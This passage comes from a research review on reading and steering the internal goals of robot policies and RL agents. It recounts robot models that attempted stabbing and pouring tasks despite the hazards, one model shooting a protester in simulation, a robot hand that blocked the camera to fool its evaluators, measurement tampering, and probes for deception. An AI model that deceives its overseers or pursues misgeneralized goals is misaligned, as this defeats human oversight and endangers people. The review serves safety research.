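Sun and colleagues found four patterns in the transcripts from the physical robot. Sometimes the model was unsure what an object was. In 35 of the 69 refusals over the doll that came before any movement, the model's reason was that the doll might be a real infant. More often, the model misidentified the object, as when GPT-6 Sol described the doll as "a white bag-like object". Some models named the object but did not mention its danger. Fable read both chemical labels in 21 of 22 trials, and in 18 of those 21 it still tried to pour. GPT-5.6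 Sol recognised the doll three times but still went ahead with the stabbing.

These categories depend on what the models wrote. In the 174 runs where a model complied with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability. The models may not have made the connection while controlling the robot, or they may have represented the danger without writing about it. A model that missed the connection would need help with reasoning, while one that represented the danger would need a change in how it acts on what it has worked out. A well-tested probe could help distinguish these cases, but only the developers can read the activations of these closed models.

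In the transcripts, only 12 of 214 safety refusals came after the task had begun, and in 11 of those 12 the relevant cue was already visible in the first camera frame. Sun and colleagues suggest that models check for harm once at the start and rarely again. A sensible first message therefore gives an overseer little assurance about the rest of a run.

*SayDo* (2026) studies similar failures in simulation, covering six models and eleven tasks. It uses a language model to classify whether the tested model noticed the hazard. This separates noticing from acting, but still relies on behaviour.

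Goals are just as hard to infer from actions. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models to deliver a package using a simulated robot that had a gun. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance, then continued the delivery. The protester was aggressive, so the model might have represented them as an obstacle, a threat, or both. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone, so the result doesn't apply to all current models.

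RoboHarm is also limited because it uses one wording for each task and relies on a language model to label the simulated runs. Models may refuse more often when they detect that they are being tested, so the refusal rate in real use could be even lower. The results strengthen the case for safety gates outside the model, which do not depend on the model refusing.

### When the overseer's camera misleads

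The researchers in these tests knew what was on the table, but an overseer who relies on a camera may not. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using human judgements of short video clips. The hand instead placed itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object, and the evaluators rewarded it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

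Training favoured movements that looked right to the evaluators, including blocking the view, so the hand could learn to deceive them without having a concept of deception.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu generalised the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. The system chooses actions that lead to a video people like. A thief could take the diamond and place a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast that video accurately, the predictor may have to represent the screen and the theft, even though a person watching would see only a safe diamond.

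The obvious solution is to train another network, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's activations. Suppose z stands for these activations. Let t(z) be the answer that matches what the predictor represents, and h(z) the answer that a person would give after watching the video. People label the training examples, using cases where they are confident and correct. On all of those examples

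t(z) = h(z)

so training gives a reporter that computes h the same score as one that computes t. The two differ only when the camera misleads people, which is exactly when the overseer needs the reporter. A reporter that computes h would say that the diamond is safe.

A linear probe on a robot has the same difficulty. It helps to stage some deceptions and label them correctly. For example, researchers could place the soup can behind the basket so that it appears to be inside, check its position by hand, and label the activations "not in the basket". A probe that only predicted what a person would see on the screen would then make errors in training. But this covers only the deceptions people think to stage. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that would also work for tampering that humans can't understand. They considered several, such as penalising complicated reporters, and described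 a case where each might fail.

Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built a more modest experimental version in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each example has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. Sometimes all of them indicate success because the outcome occurred, and sometimes because something tampered with the measurements. The task is to tell these cases apart using a model that predicts the measurements accurately. Some techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets, but none solved the task completely. All four datasets are text, so the results do not show how well the techniques would detect a blocked or replaced camera view.

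### Probes for deception

Besides probes for facts about a scene, such as the can's position, researchers have trained probes to detect deception itself, whatever the subject. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a text task in which a language model received contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest, and on simple role-play. On other text tasks, including one in which the model hid insider trading, the probes had an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

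Such a probe may work on text but fail when the false statement concerns something the model saw. Hasani Balyani measured only reports, as did Lai and Huang, so their studies do not test this. The axis task could, because it presents the same misreport with the position given as text or as an image. A researcher could train a probe on shaded and truthful text reports from Qwen2.5-VL 3B and apply it to the image version. The plain instruction to add or subtract three would be an essential control, because a probe that responds just as strongly there may have learned to detect the arithmetic rather than the misreporting.

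## Experiments on game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

The robot tests left unclear which goals the models were pursuing, and outsiders can't know which goals would have fitted those models' training. Researchers who train a small agent on a video game can know this, because they can design the training levels so that two goals always earn the same reward. They can then build new levels where the goals conflict, and compare what the agent does with what its activations represent.

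### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues published the first experiments to demonstrate this kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the layout changed from level to level, but the coin always stood against a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

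The cheese maze experiment worked the same way. During training, the walls changed in every maze, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner.

In both games the agent kept its skills, and this distinguishes goal misgeneralization from ordinary failure in new conditions. The researchers' formal definition compares two explanations of a path τ through the new levels. One is that the path came from an agent pursuing some goal R, and the other is that it came from an arbitrary policy with no goal:

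p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each goal R or policy d. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward and p_agent is, on average, higher than p_device. In a small grid world, paths that led to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that got stuck after the starting point changed. The sums quickly become intractable in larger worlds, so in CoinRun the researchers had to infer the goal from the agent's behavior.

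Identifying which wrong goal an agent has learned is harder than showing that it ignores the coin. The CoinRun results were consistent with both "move right" and "go to the end wall". To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which supports "move right".

But the agent also has a component called the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. In the permeable-wall test, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and in general a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimate would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

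Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A designer who already suspects that the agent confuses the coin with the end of the level can easily add such levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested a method that depends less on how common they are. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent earns on a level and the best it could have earned. A rare level where the wrong goal fails hardly affects average reward, but it can have the highest regret. In simulated grid worlds, training methods based on regret were more robust to goal misgeneralization than training on random levels, although they didn't always find the ideal policy.

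### Colour or shape

The coin and cheese experiments tested whether an agent had learned to pursue an object or a place. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line at random locations in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned to look for the colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They first noticed that shrinking the original images to the size the agent received made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. After they redrew both objects and simplified the maze, most of their first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When they made the line green instead of red, many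 agents chose it. These agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels.

The researchers attribute this to the way the agent receives colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow has high values in both the red and green grids. An agent could learn to detect a yellow line through either grid, and nothing in training favoured one. To check this, they compared each agent's preference for a green line over a red line with its preference for a yellow gem over a red line. One preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other, so the choice of grid explains much of the behaviour but not all of it.

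An overseer who had listed colour and shape as the possible goals would have missed the cue that many of these agents used. Inspecting one agent would also have revealed little about another. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### Inside the maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and its input is a 64-by-64-pixel image of the maze. A convolutional layer applies the same small detectors at every position. Each detector's output, called a channel, is a grid that roughly preserves the layout of the maze.

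The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top right corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it did not always pursue the wrong goal. A simple classifier predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, using the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The agent was less likely to go for cheese that was further away.

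Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. The distances alone don't prove this, because the network might detect distant cheese less reliably.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. The researchers moved the cheese and found 11 channels in which a patch of positive activation moved with it. They then tested these channels by activation patching, replacing their activations in 200 mazes with activations from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore mainly carry the location of the cheese, along with something else that affects the agent slightly.

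A smaller test on 30 mazes used 11 randomly chosen channels as a control. Patching the 11 cheese channels changed the probabilities of the agent's moves by an average of 0.88 percentage points when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26 when its location was random. Patching the control channels changed them by 0.60 and 0.54 points, so the location of the cheese made little difference there.

The best-known result came from changing a single activation. The researchers chose a location in the maze, set the corresponding activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and the agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the direct path to the chosen square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of its t moves:

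P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · π_t)^(1/t)

where π_i is the probability that the agent makes the right move at step i. This measures reliability per step. For example, an agent that makes each of ten moves with probability 0.9 scores 0.9, although it completes the whole path without a mistake only 35% of the time. In mazes 13 squares wide, with the cheese removed, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

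Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. When the researchers inserted activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway.

They also steered the agent with differences between activations. Subtracting the difference between its activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without cheese made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding this difference had no effect. Adding a similar direction for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to.

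Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels goal representations, but the evidence also fits the possibility that the channels only represent where the cheese is and a later part of the network determines how the agent responds. In many mazes, subtracting the cheese direction had the same effect as hiding the cheese, as one would expect if the edit changed what the agent perceived. The channels also track the cheese, which was the intended goal. The researchers found a direction that strengthened the agent's tendency to go to the corner, but no comparable set of channels for the corner. They knew to investigate the corner only because earlier experiments had shown the agent going there.

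### Where readable features failed to appear

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already studied the internals of a CoinRun agent in an earlier version of the game. They estimated how much each part of a layer contributed to the agent's prediction of success, and grouped channels that tended to be active together. Some groups responded to recognisable objects, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

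They tested these interpretations by editing the network's weights to make it ignore one kind of hazard, then running each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed because of each hazard.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
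| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

The edits were specific but incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them, so the edited agent must still have detected many buzzsaws some other way.

All of these readable features came from the third of the network's five convolutional layers. The researchers found the other layers much harder to interpret. Earlier layers seemed to have memorised particular arrangements of coloured pixels, while later ones mixed objects together. Feature visualisation had worked well on InceptionV1, but here it produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer, whatever adjustments the researchers tried.

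Interpretable features also depended on varied training. Two researchers rated the features of agents trained on different numbers of levels. They judged between 4% and 53% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, depending on the rater and the training run, and between 70% and 96% in agents trained on 100,000. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. The researchers suggest that a network develops interpretable features for the things that vary in its training, because it needs a general way of recognising something only if that thing varies. They describe this explanation as highly unproven.

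If that is right, an agent's goals will be harder to read from its network. Goal misgeneralization arises when two things do not vary independently in training, and training then does little to make a network represent them separately. In this version of CoinRun, too, the coin was at the end of the level, so an overseer who saw that a coin feature raised the agent's prediction of success could not have told whether the agent would follow a coin placed somewhere else. In Langosco and colleagues' agent, a similar analysis highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

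### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull a box back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had no built-in model of how the game works and received a symbolic description of the board instead of an image. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the raw board, and the predicted directions usually joined up into a route.

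To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and another 200 with the same choice for a box. They then added the probes' directions to the agent's activations to mark the short path as unused and point towards the long one. When they did this at the last of three layers, the agent took the long path in 98.8% of cases and pushed the box along the long path in 80.6%. With random directions of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

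In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested similar probes on harder levels. Their network had 1.29 million parameters and received an image with one pixel for each square. In the table, accuracy is an F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds (100 is perfect). The other columns show how often editing the activations changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The best case counts an edit as successful if it worked for any alternative that did not obviously trap a box.

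| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1) | Average effect (%) | Best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The box probe predicted moves about 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The other probes again show that information a probe can decode may have little causal effect, at least through the direction the probe finds.

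A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found the planned moves without using probes. Individual channels showed them, with separate channels for up, down, left and right. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next move in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. Erasing the memory of all 59 channels that held the plan cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the memory of the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The researchers also worked out from the weights how the network extends a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target, and they found the same mechanism in four more networks.

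This is much closer to a full explanation than anything available for the maze agent, but it reveals the agent's plan, not its goal. Knowing where the agent will push a box on this board could be enough for an overseer to stop a bad move in time, but not to predict what the agent would do if the targets changed colour or the boxes no longer earned a reward. The probe for the next target came closest to reading a goal, and it was the weakest of the four. Taufeeque and colleagues also searched for a representation of how good each plan was and did not find one.

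### Forecasting goals from training history

Researchers can also predict an agent's goals from its training history, without using its activations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents were trained on one goal object, and 96 were trained on one and then another. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, running all 276 pairs of 24 objects 100 times each, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

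The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.7% of those pairs. Shape usually affected the choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second, and an agent that already preferred one feature of its new goal learned less about the others.

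Brown and Young's forecasting method simulates training with 10 numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. In the simplest case, an agent trains on a single object A, and the predicted value of another object B is

v_B = v_A · K(A, B) / K(A, A)

where K measures how similar two objects are to this kind of network. Suppose a shared shape adds 4 to K and a shared colour adds 1. If training gives a red cross a value of 5, a blue cross gets 4 and a red ring gets 1. The method then predicts that the agent will choose the blue cross about 20 times as often as the red ring, since e^(4−1) ≈ 20.

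The researchers added 190 agents trained with distracting objects and compared their method with simpler versions and with random guessing. One version used only the last training stage, one ignored the order of the stages, and one assumed that learning about one feature never affects another. The full method had the lowest error in every test, including when they fitted it to agents with one training stage and used it to predict agents with two. The version that ignored order came close, so the order of the goals mattered less than which goals were included.

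Each agent had only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show that the seed can make a large difference. So the method may be better at describing what a type of training tends to produce than at finding one unusual agent among 512. Activations could help find such an agent, since they come from the specific agent someone is about to use.

### Has anyone found the wrong goal from the inside first?

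Mini and colleagues chose their network because it was already known to misgeneralize. Langosco and colleagues examined their critic after watching the agent run past the coin. The Sokoban researchers studied planning in agents with no known conflict between goals. None of these studies predicted a wrong goal from the activations of an ordinary neural network before it appeared in the agent's behaviour.

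The closest successes involve agents designed to be readable. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents for Atari games that choose moves with a decision tree based on named quantities, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle. The researchers credit this design with revealing a previously unknown problem in Pong. The computer opponent always follows the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. When the researchers hid the opponent, standard neural-network agents failed to catch the ball, although maps of what those agents relied on had looked sensible. Removing the opponent's position from the readable agent's inputs fixed the problem.

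The agent that took a shortcut in Pong arguably relied on a spurious cue rather than learning a wrong goal, since it may still have been trying to return the ball. The researchers also gave it the objects' positions, so it did not have to learn to find them in an image.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a clearer prediction in a grid world with lava. The agent's policy was a decision tree whose rules kept an empty space on the agent's left and avoided stepping into lava. This was enough to reach the goal in the one training layout, but someone reading the rules could tell that the agent would fail if the goal moved. New layouts then tested the prediction, and training on varied layouts produced a tree that solved them. The study was designed to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, not to search for an unsuspected fault.

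A fair test for ordinary networks would be easy to run in a maze. One team would train agents with several possible goals, and another would inspect the activations and record its predictions before anyone tested the agents in new mazes. Access to the activations would have helped only if these predictions were more accurate than a forecast based on training history alone.

Even success in that test might not carry over to robots. The maze agent's channels preserve the layout of the maze, so researchers could find the cheese by looking at the channels. They could also easily move the cheese thousands of times, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train a new agent in about 40 minutes. OpenVLA has 2,000 times as many parameters as the maze agent and takes its goal from a written instruction. Researchers would have to work out which goals its training data did not distinguish before looking for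 competing goals in its activations.

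## Experiments inside robot policies

The instruction given to a VLA names a goal, but it doesn't determine how the policy learns to use that instruction. If a soup can was in the same place in every demonstration, the policy may have learned either to look for the soup or to move the gripper along a familiar path. Grant and colleagues tried to distinguish these two possibilities by recording a policy's activations during one task and replaying them during another.

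### Replaying one task during another

Suppose a robot has put the soup can in the basket, and the researchers have saved its activations at every step. They then show the robot a different scene, tell it to fetch the milk, and overwrite its activations at each step t with the saved ones:

H_t (milk run) ← H_t (soup run)

In π0.5, they replaced the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers with saved ones, for all 50 movement steps being generated. They reasoned that the policy would use the new scene to find its target if the saved activations held a concept of the task, but that the arm would go to where the soup had been if they held a path.

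The override rate measures which task the resulting movements resemble. Let a_t be the movement after the injection, and let a_t^soup and a_t^milk be the movements from ordinary runs of the two tasks. The cosine of two movements is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Then

Δ_t = cos(a_t, a_t^soup) − cos(a_t, a_t^milk)

override rate = P(Δ_t > 0.05, given that |Δ_t| > 0.05)

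The condition leaves out near-ties, where the movement resembles both tasks about equally. For example, if five steps have Δ values of 0.60, 0.30, 0.02, −0.01 and −0.40, the near-ties are 0.02 and −0.01. Soup wins two of the other three steps, so the override rate is 67%. If every positive value counted as a win for soup, it would win three of the five steps, and the rate would be 60%.

The researchers tested five VLAs, including two not yet mentioned in this report. SmolVLA is a small model with 450 million parameters, and GR00T N1.5 is a 3-billion-parameter model from a family designed for humanoid robots.

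| Model | Override rate without near-ties (%) | With near-ties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 39.5 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 |

Near-ties hardly ever occurred in π0.5, but they made up 60% of the steps in X-VLA, so X-VLA's 99.8% describes only the remaining 40%. GR00T's figure drops because the lower one compares the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded movement. Near-ties accounted for only 5.6% of its cases. SmolVLA's 52.1% is an average of two very different results. Injecting activations into its action expert gave 78.6% and tended to send the arm to the wrong place, while injecting them into the vision-language part gave 25.6% and tended to make the arm stall.

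A high override rate is also limited evidence of a stored path. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the order of the saved steps, the rate in one test of π0.5 fell only from 100% to 87%. In three versions of the policy that they fine-tuned, it fell from 100% to between 70% and 83%. Much of the effect therefore depends on the general direction of the soup movements and not on their sequence.

### The same test on a physical arm

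Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and the resulting policy succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary runs. They then chose two of the tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one. They gave the policy the instruction for one task while injecting activations from the other.

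With the toy instruction and the block activations, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 runs. With the block instruction and the toy activations, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 runs. In the other eight, it also reached for the toy first but failed to grasp it. The arm did the uninstructed task in none of the 49 runs without an injection, and in one of the 48 runs where a random direction of the same size was injected.

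Grant and colleagues then moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the object's old position and closed its gripper there, usually on empty air. When two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. They conclude that the policy represents a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

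### A path or a goal?

The injection point weakens this conclusion, because almost no computation separates the last two layers of the action expert from the motor command. The expert also starts from random noise, and in the physical tests the researchers reused the noise from the recorded run. They report that in simulation, saved activations and saved noise together reproduce the original movement exactly. The injection then amounts to replaying recorded motor commands, which will send the arm to the old position whatever the policy has learned about soup or blocks. So the method nearly guarantees the result of 50 out of 50.

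By contrast, when the researchers gave the policy the matching instruction and injected nothing, it reached for the object in its new position, so it could use its cameras to correct its aim, at least over 10 to 15 centimetres.

Grant and colleagues also looked for the goal earlier in the network, in the vision-language part. They replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of the same length, which left most policies unable to do the chosen task. They then calculated the difference in activations between the true instruction and the filler, and added it back at a single layer. In π0.5, one direction, the same for every word of the instruction, was enough. In SmolVLA, a single direction failed but a separate difference for each position worked, and the researchers also used separate differences in the remaining three models. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot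 completed the chosen task.

| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 93 | 92 | 96 | 91 | 100 |
| Filler only | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Filler, with difference added | 75 | 52 | 56 | 93 | 27 |
| Filler, with random edit of the same size | 4 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Filler, with another task's difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edit restored the task in four of the five models but had no effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part. The two controls show that the effect depended on the edit's content. The edit is better evidence about goals than the replay, because the policy still had to generate the movement. In π0.5, the edit worked at layers 2 and 5, whereas an earlier search at layers 9 and 13 had found nothing, so the policy evidently processes its instruction in the early layers.

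But "goal" has a narrow meaning here. The edit selected one of several tasks that the policy had already practised in that scene. The researchers applied it when the policy had no instruction, and did not test whether it could override a competing one. They also computed the edit from runs in the same scene, so it could mean "fetch the soup" or "go to where the soup stands". Repeating the edit after moving the soup would help to distinguish these, because the arm should go to the soup's new position if the edit selects an object and to the old position if it selects a place.

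Other findings suggest that these policies rely heavily on location. When Grant and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction but left the scene alone, the final position of π0.5's gripper did not change reliably, although one of the three tests had only 60 runs. They also cite Quanyi Li's finding that the older π0 associates object names with where those objects appeared in demonstrations.

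The current evidence fits a policy in which the vision-language part selects a practised task and the action expert turns that choice into movement, with some correction from the cameras. An overseer who wants to read the goal would therefore do better to look early in the vision-language part than late in the expert. In the expert's last layer, a classifier could tell four tasks apart with 71.9% accuracy using only a few directions. But when the researchers copied the 20 most informative numbers from one task into another, for three of five task pairs the robot still did its original task in every run. This suggests that those numbers no longer control the goal by the last layer, even though it can still be read there.

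### Instructions that the network encodes but does not follow

Probes could identify the kind of prompt almost perfectly, yet adding "do not" to the instruction did not stop π0.5. It completed the task in 96.7% of runs with the prohibition and 86.7% with the ordinary instruction. A probe can detect a prompt containing "do not" from those words alone, even if the network does not represent what they forbid. To tell whether a prohibition has taken effect, an overseer would need to find activations that change when the robot actually refrains from the task.

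VLA-Trace (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adds some support using a different method. The study followed π0.5 and OpenVLA through several stages of training and blocked attention between parts of the networks. According to Grant and colleagues' summary, both models could connect their behaviour to the visible scene but had difficulty following instructions in detail.

The reason policies fail when objects move is less clear. Huang and colleagues blame changes in the vision encoder during fine-tuning. Grant and colleagues instead locate the problem later, in the part that produces movement, because their probes could still identify the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy. That result does not show that the encoder still represents an object's position to within a centimetre, which a precise grasp requires. Testing a probe for position on moved objects, before and after fine-tuning, would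 address the disagreement more directly.

### Steering speed and height

Replaying a whole layer changes everything the layer carries, so an overseer who wants to correct one aspect of a robot's behaviour needs a more selective intervention. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) tried to control robots through individual neurons, using a method from language-model research.

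Each layer of the transformer contains a feed-forward block, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Here x is the input to the block, wᵢ is neuron i's fixed vector, and fᵢ(x) is the neuron's activation. The researchers named each neuron by finding the words in the model's vocabulary that score highest on its vector. For one neuron in the VLM that π0 starts from, these included "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". Such neurons were about as common after robot training as before it, even though the trained policy outputs only movements. To slow a robot down, they chose a group of neurons whose words concern slowness and set each fᵢ(x) to the same fixed value α, whatever the camera showed.

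In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. The effect ranged from slightly negative to large, depending on the number of neurons and the value of α.

Häon and colleagues tested steering on a real UR5 arm using π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. They fine-tuned the model on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, but the instructions didn't mention these differences. When they steered the "low" neurons, the arm carried a toy penguin lower than in any other condition, and steering the "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements. Steering random neurons had little effect, and adding a word such as "low" to the prompt worked less well than steering. But steering the "high" and "fast" neurons left the behaviour close to normal. The researchers suggest that the policy may already have treated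 its normal movements as high and fast.

The speed result is also weaker than it appears, because the researchers did not run the steered policy in closed loop. They calculated what each steered version would do at every step, but the arm carried out only the unmodified policy's movements. The test shows that steering shortens individual movements, but not whether a steered robot would finish the task more slowly or get stuck. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of neurons can fail to distinguish "slow and careful" from "slow and stuck".

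Getting a robot to choose between objects was harder. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to a π0.5 robot facing red and yellow chips. They told the robot to approach the chips without naming a colour, and activated neurons associated with words about red or yellow. Over ten runs per condition, this did not consistently move the arm towards the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those from random vectors. Naming the colour in the prompt worked better. The words associated with a neuron are therefore only a hypothesis about what it does in a robot.

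### Observers and controllers

Häon's method applies the same value at every step, whether or not the robot needs correcting. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues first read a quantity from the activations, then make the smallest change that brings the reading into an acceptable range (*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026).

What they call an observer is a linear probe. If x is the average activation over all tokens in a layer, the reading is

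r = W · x + b

where training sets the weights W and the offset b. Suppose the operator wants r to lie between r_min and r_max. The controller adds the following vector u to every token:

- u = (r_min − r) W / ‖W‖² if r is too low
- u = (r_max − r) W / ‖W‖² if r is too high
- u = 0 otherwise

For example, let r predict how high the robot will lift a bowl, in metres, with W = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (0.02, 0.01). The reading is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. If the lift should be at least 0.20 metres, then u = 0.10 × (3, 4) / 25 = (0.012, 0.016). The new average is (0.032, 0.026), which gives a reading of 0.20. The calculation added about 1% to the time the policy took to compute movements.

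Observers could read the robot's own position accurately, and its upcoming movements less accurately, in all four VLAs that Buurmeijer and colleagues examined. They had concluded in the abstract of a workshop version that OpenVLA's activations represent these movements less well than π0.5's. In the fuller paper, they found usable information in both kinds of model, and a larger gap between simulated and real data than between designs. They tested OpenVLA only on real data, so its design may not explain the difference from π0.5.

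Buurmeijer and colleagues then used the controller on π0.5 in closed-loop rollouts. For the bowl-lifting constraint, it worked much better than prompting. But limiting the movement commands directly also worked well, and it needs no access to activations. The controller is more useful for choices that can't be written as a simple formula for movement, such as which end of a bottle to hold. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice, in 100 simulated runs for the bottle and 50 physical runs for each of the others.

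| Method | Bottle by its base | Mug by its handle | Banana, not fork, for blender | Glass, not plastic, for oven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 28% | 14% | 52% | 48% |
| Prompting | 40% | 46% | 40% | 62% |
| Häon's method | 3% | 38% | 64% | 94% |
| Controller | 73% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

These are the best results so far for steering what a physical robot does, and the robot still grasped or picked up something in every hardware run. They are weaker as evidence that the observer represents "banana" or "safe". The unmodified policy chose between the objects about equally often, so many kinds of intervention might make it favor one, and the comparison did not include a random direction of the same size. The researchers fitted each observer to 50 runs of the unmodified policy on the same task, so the observer could have learned which object the robot was about to pick up, or only which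 way the arm tended to go.

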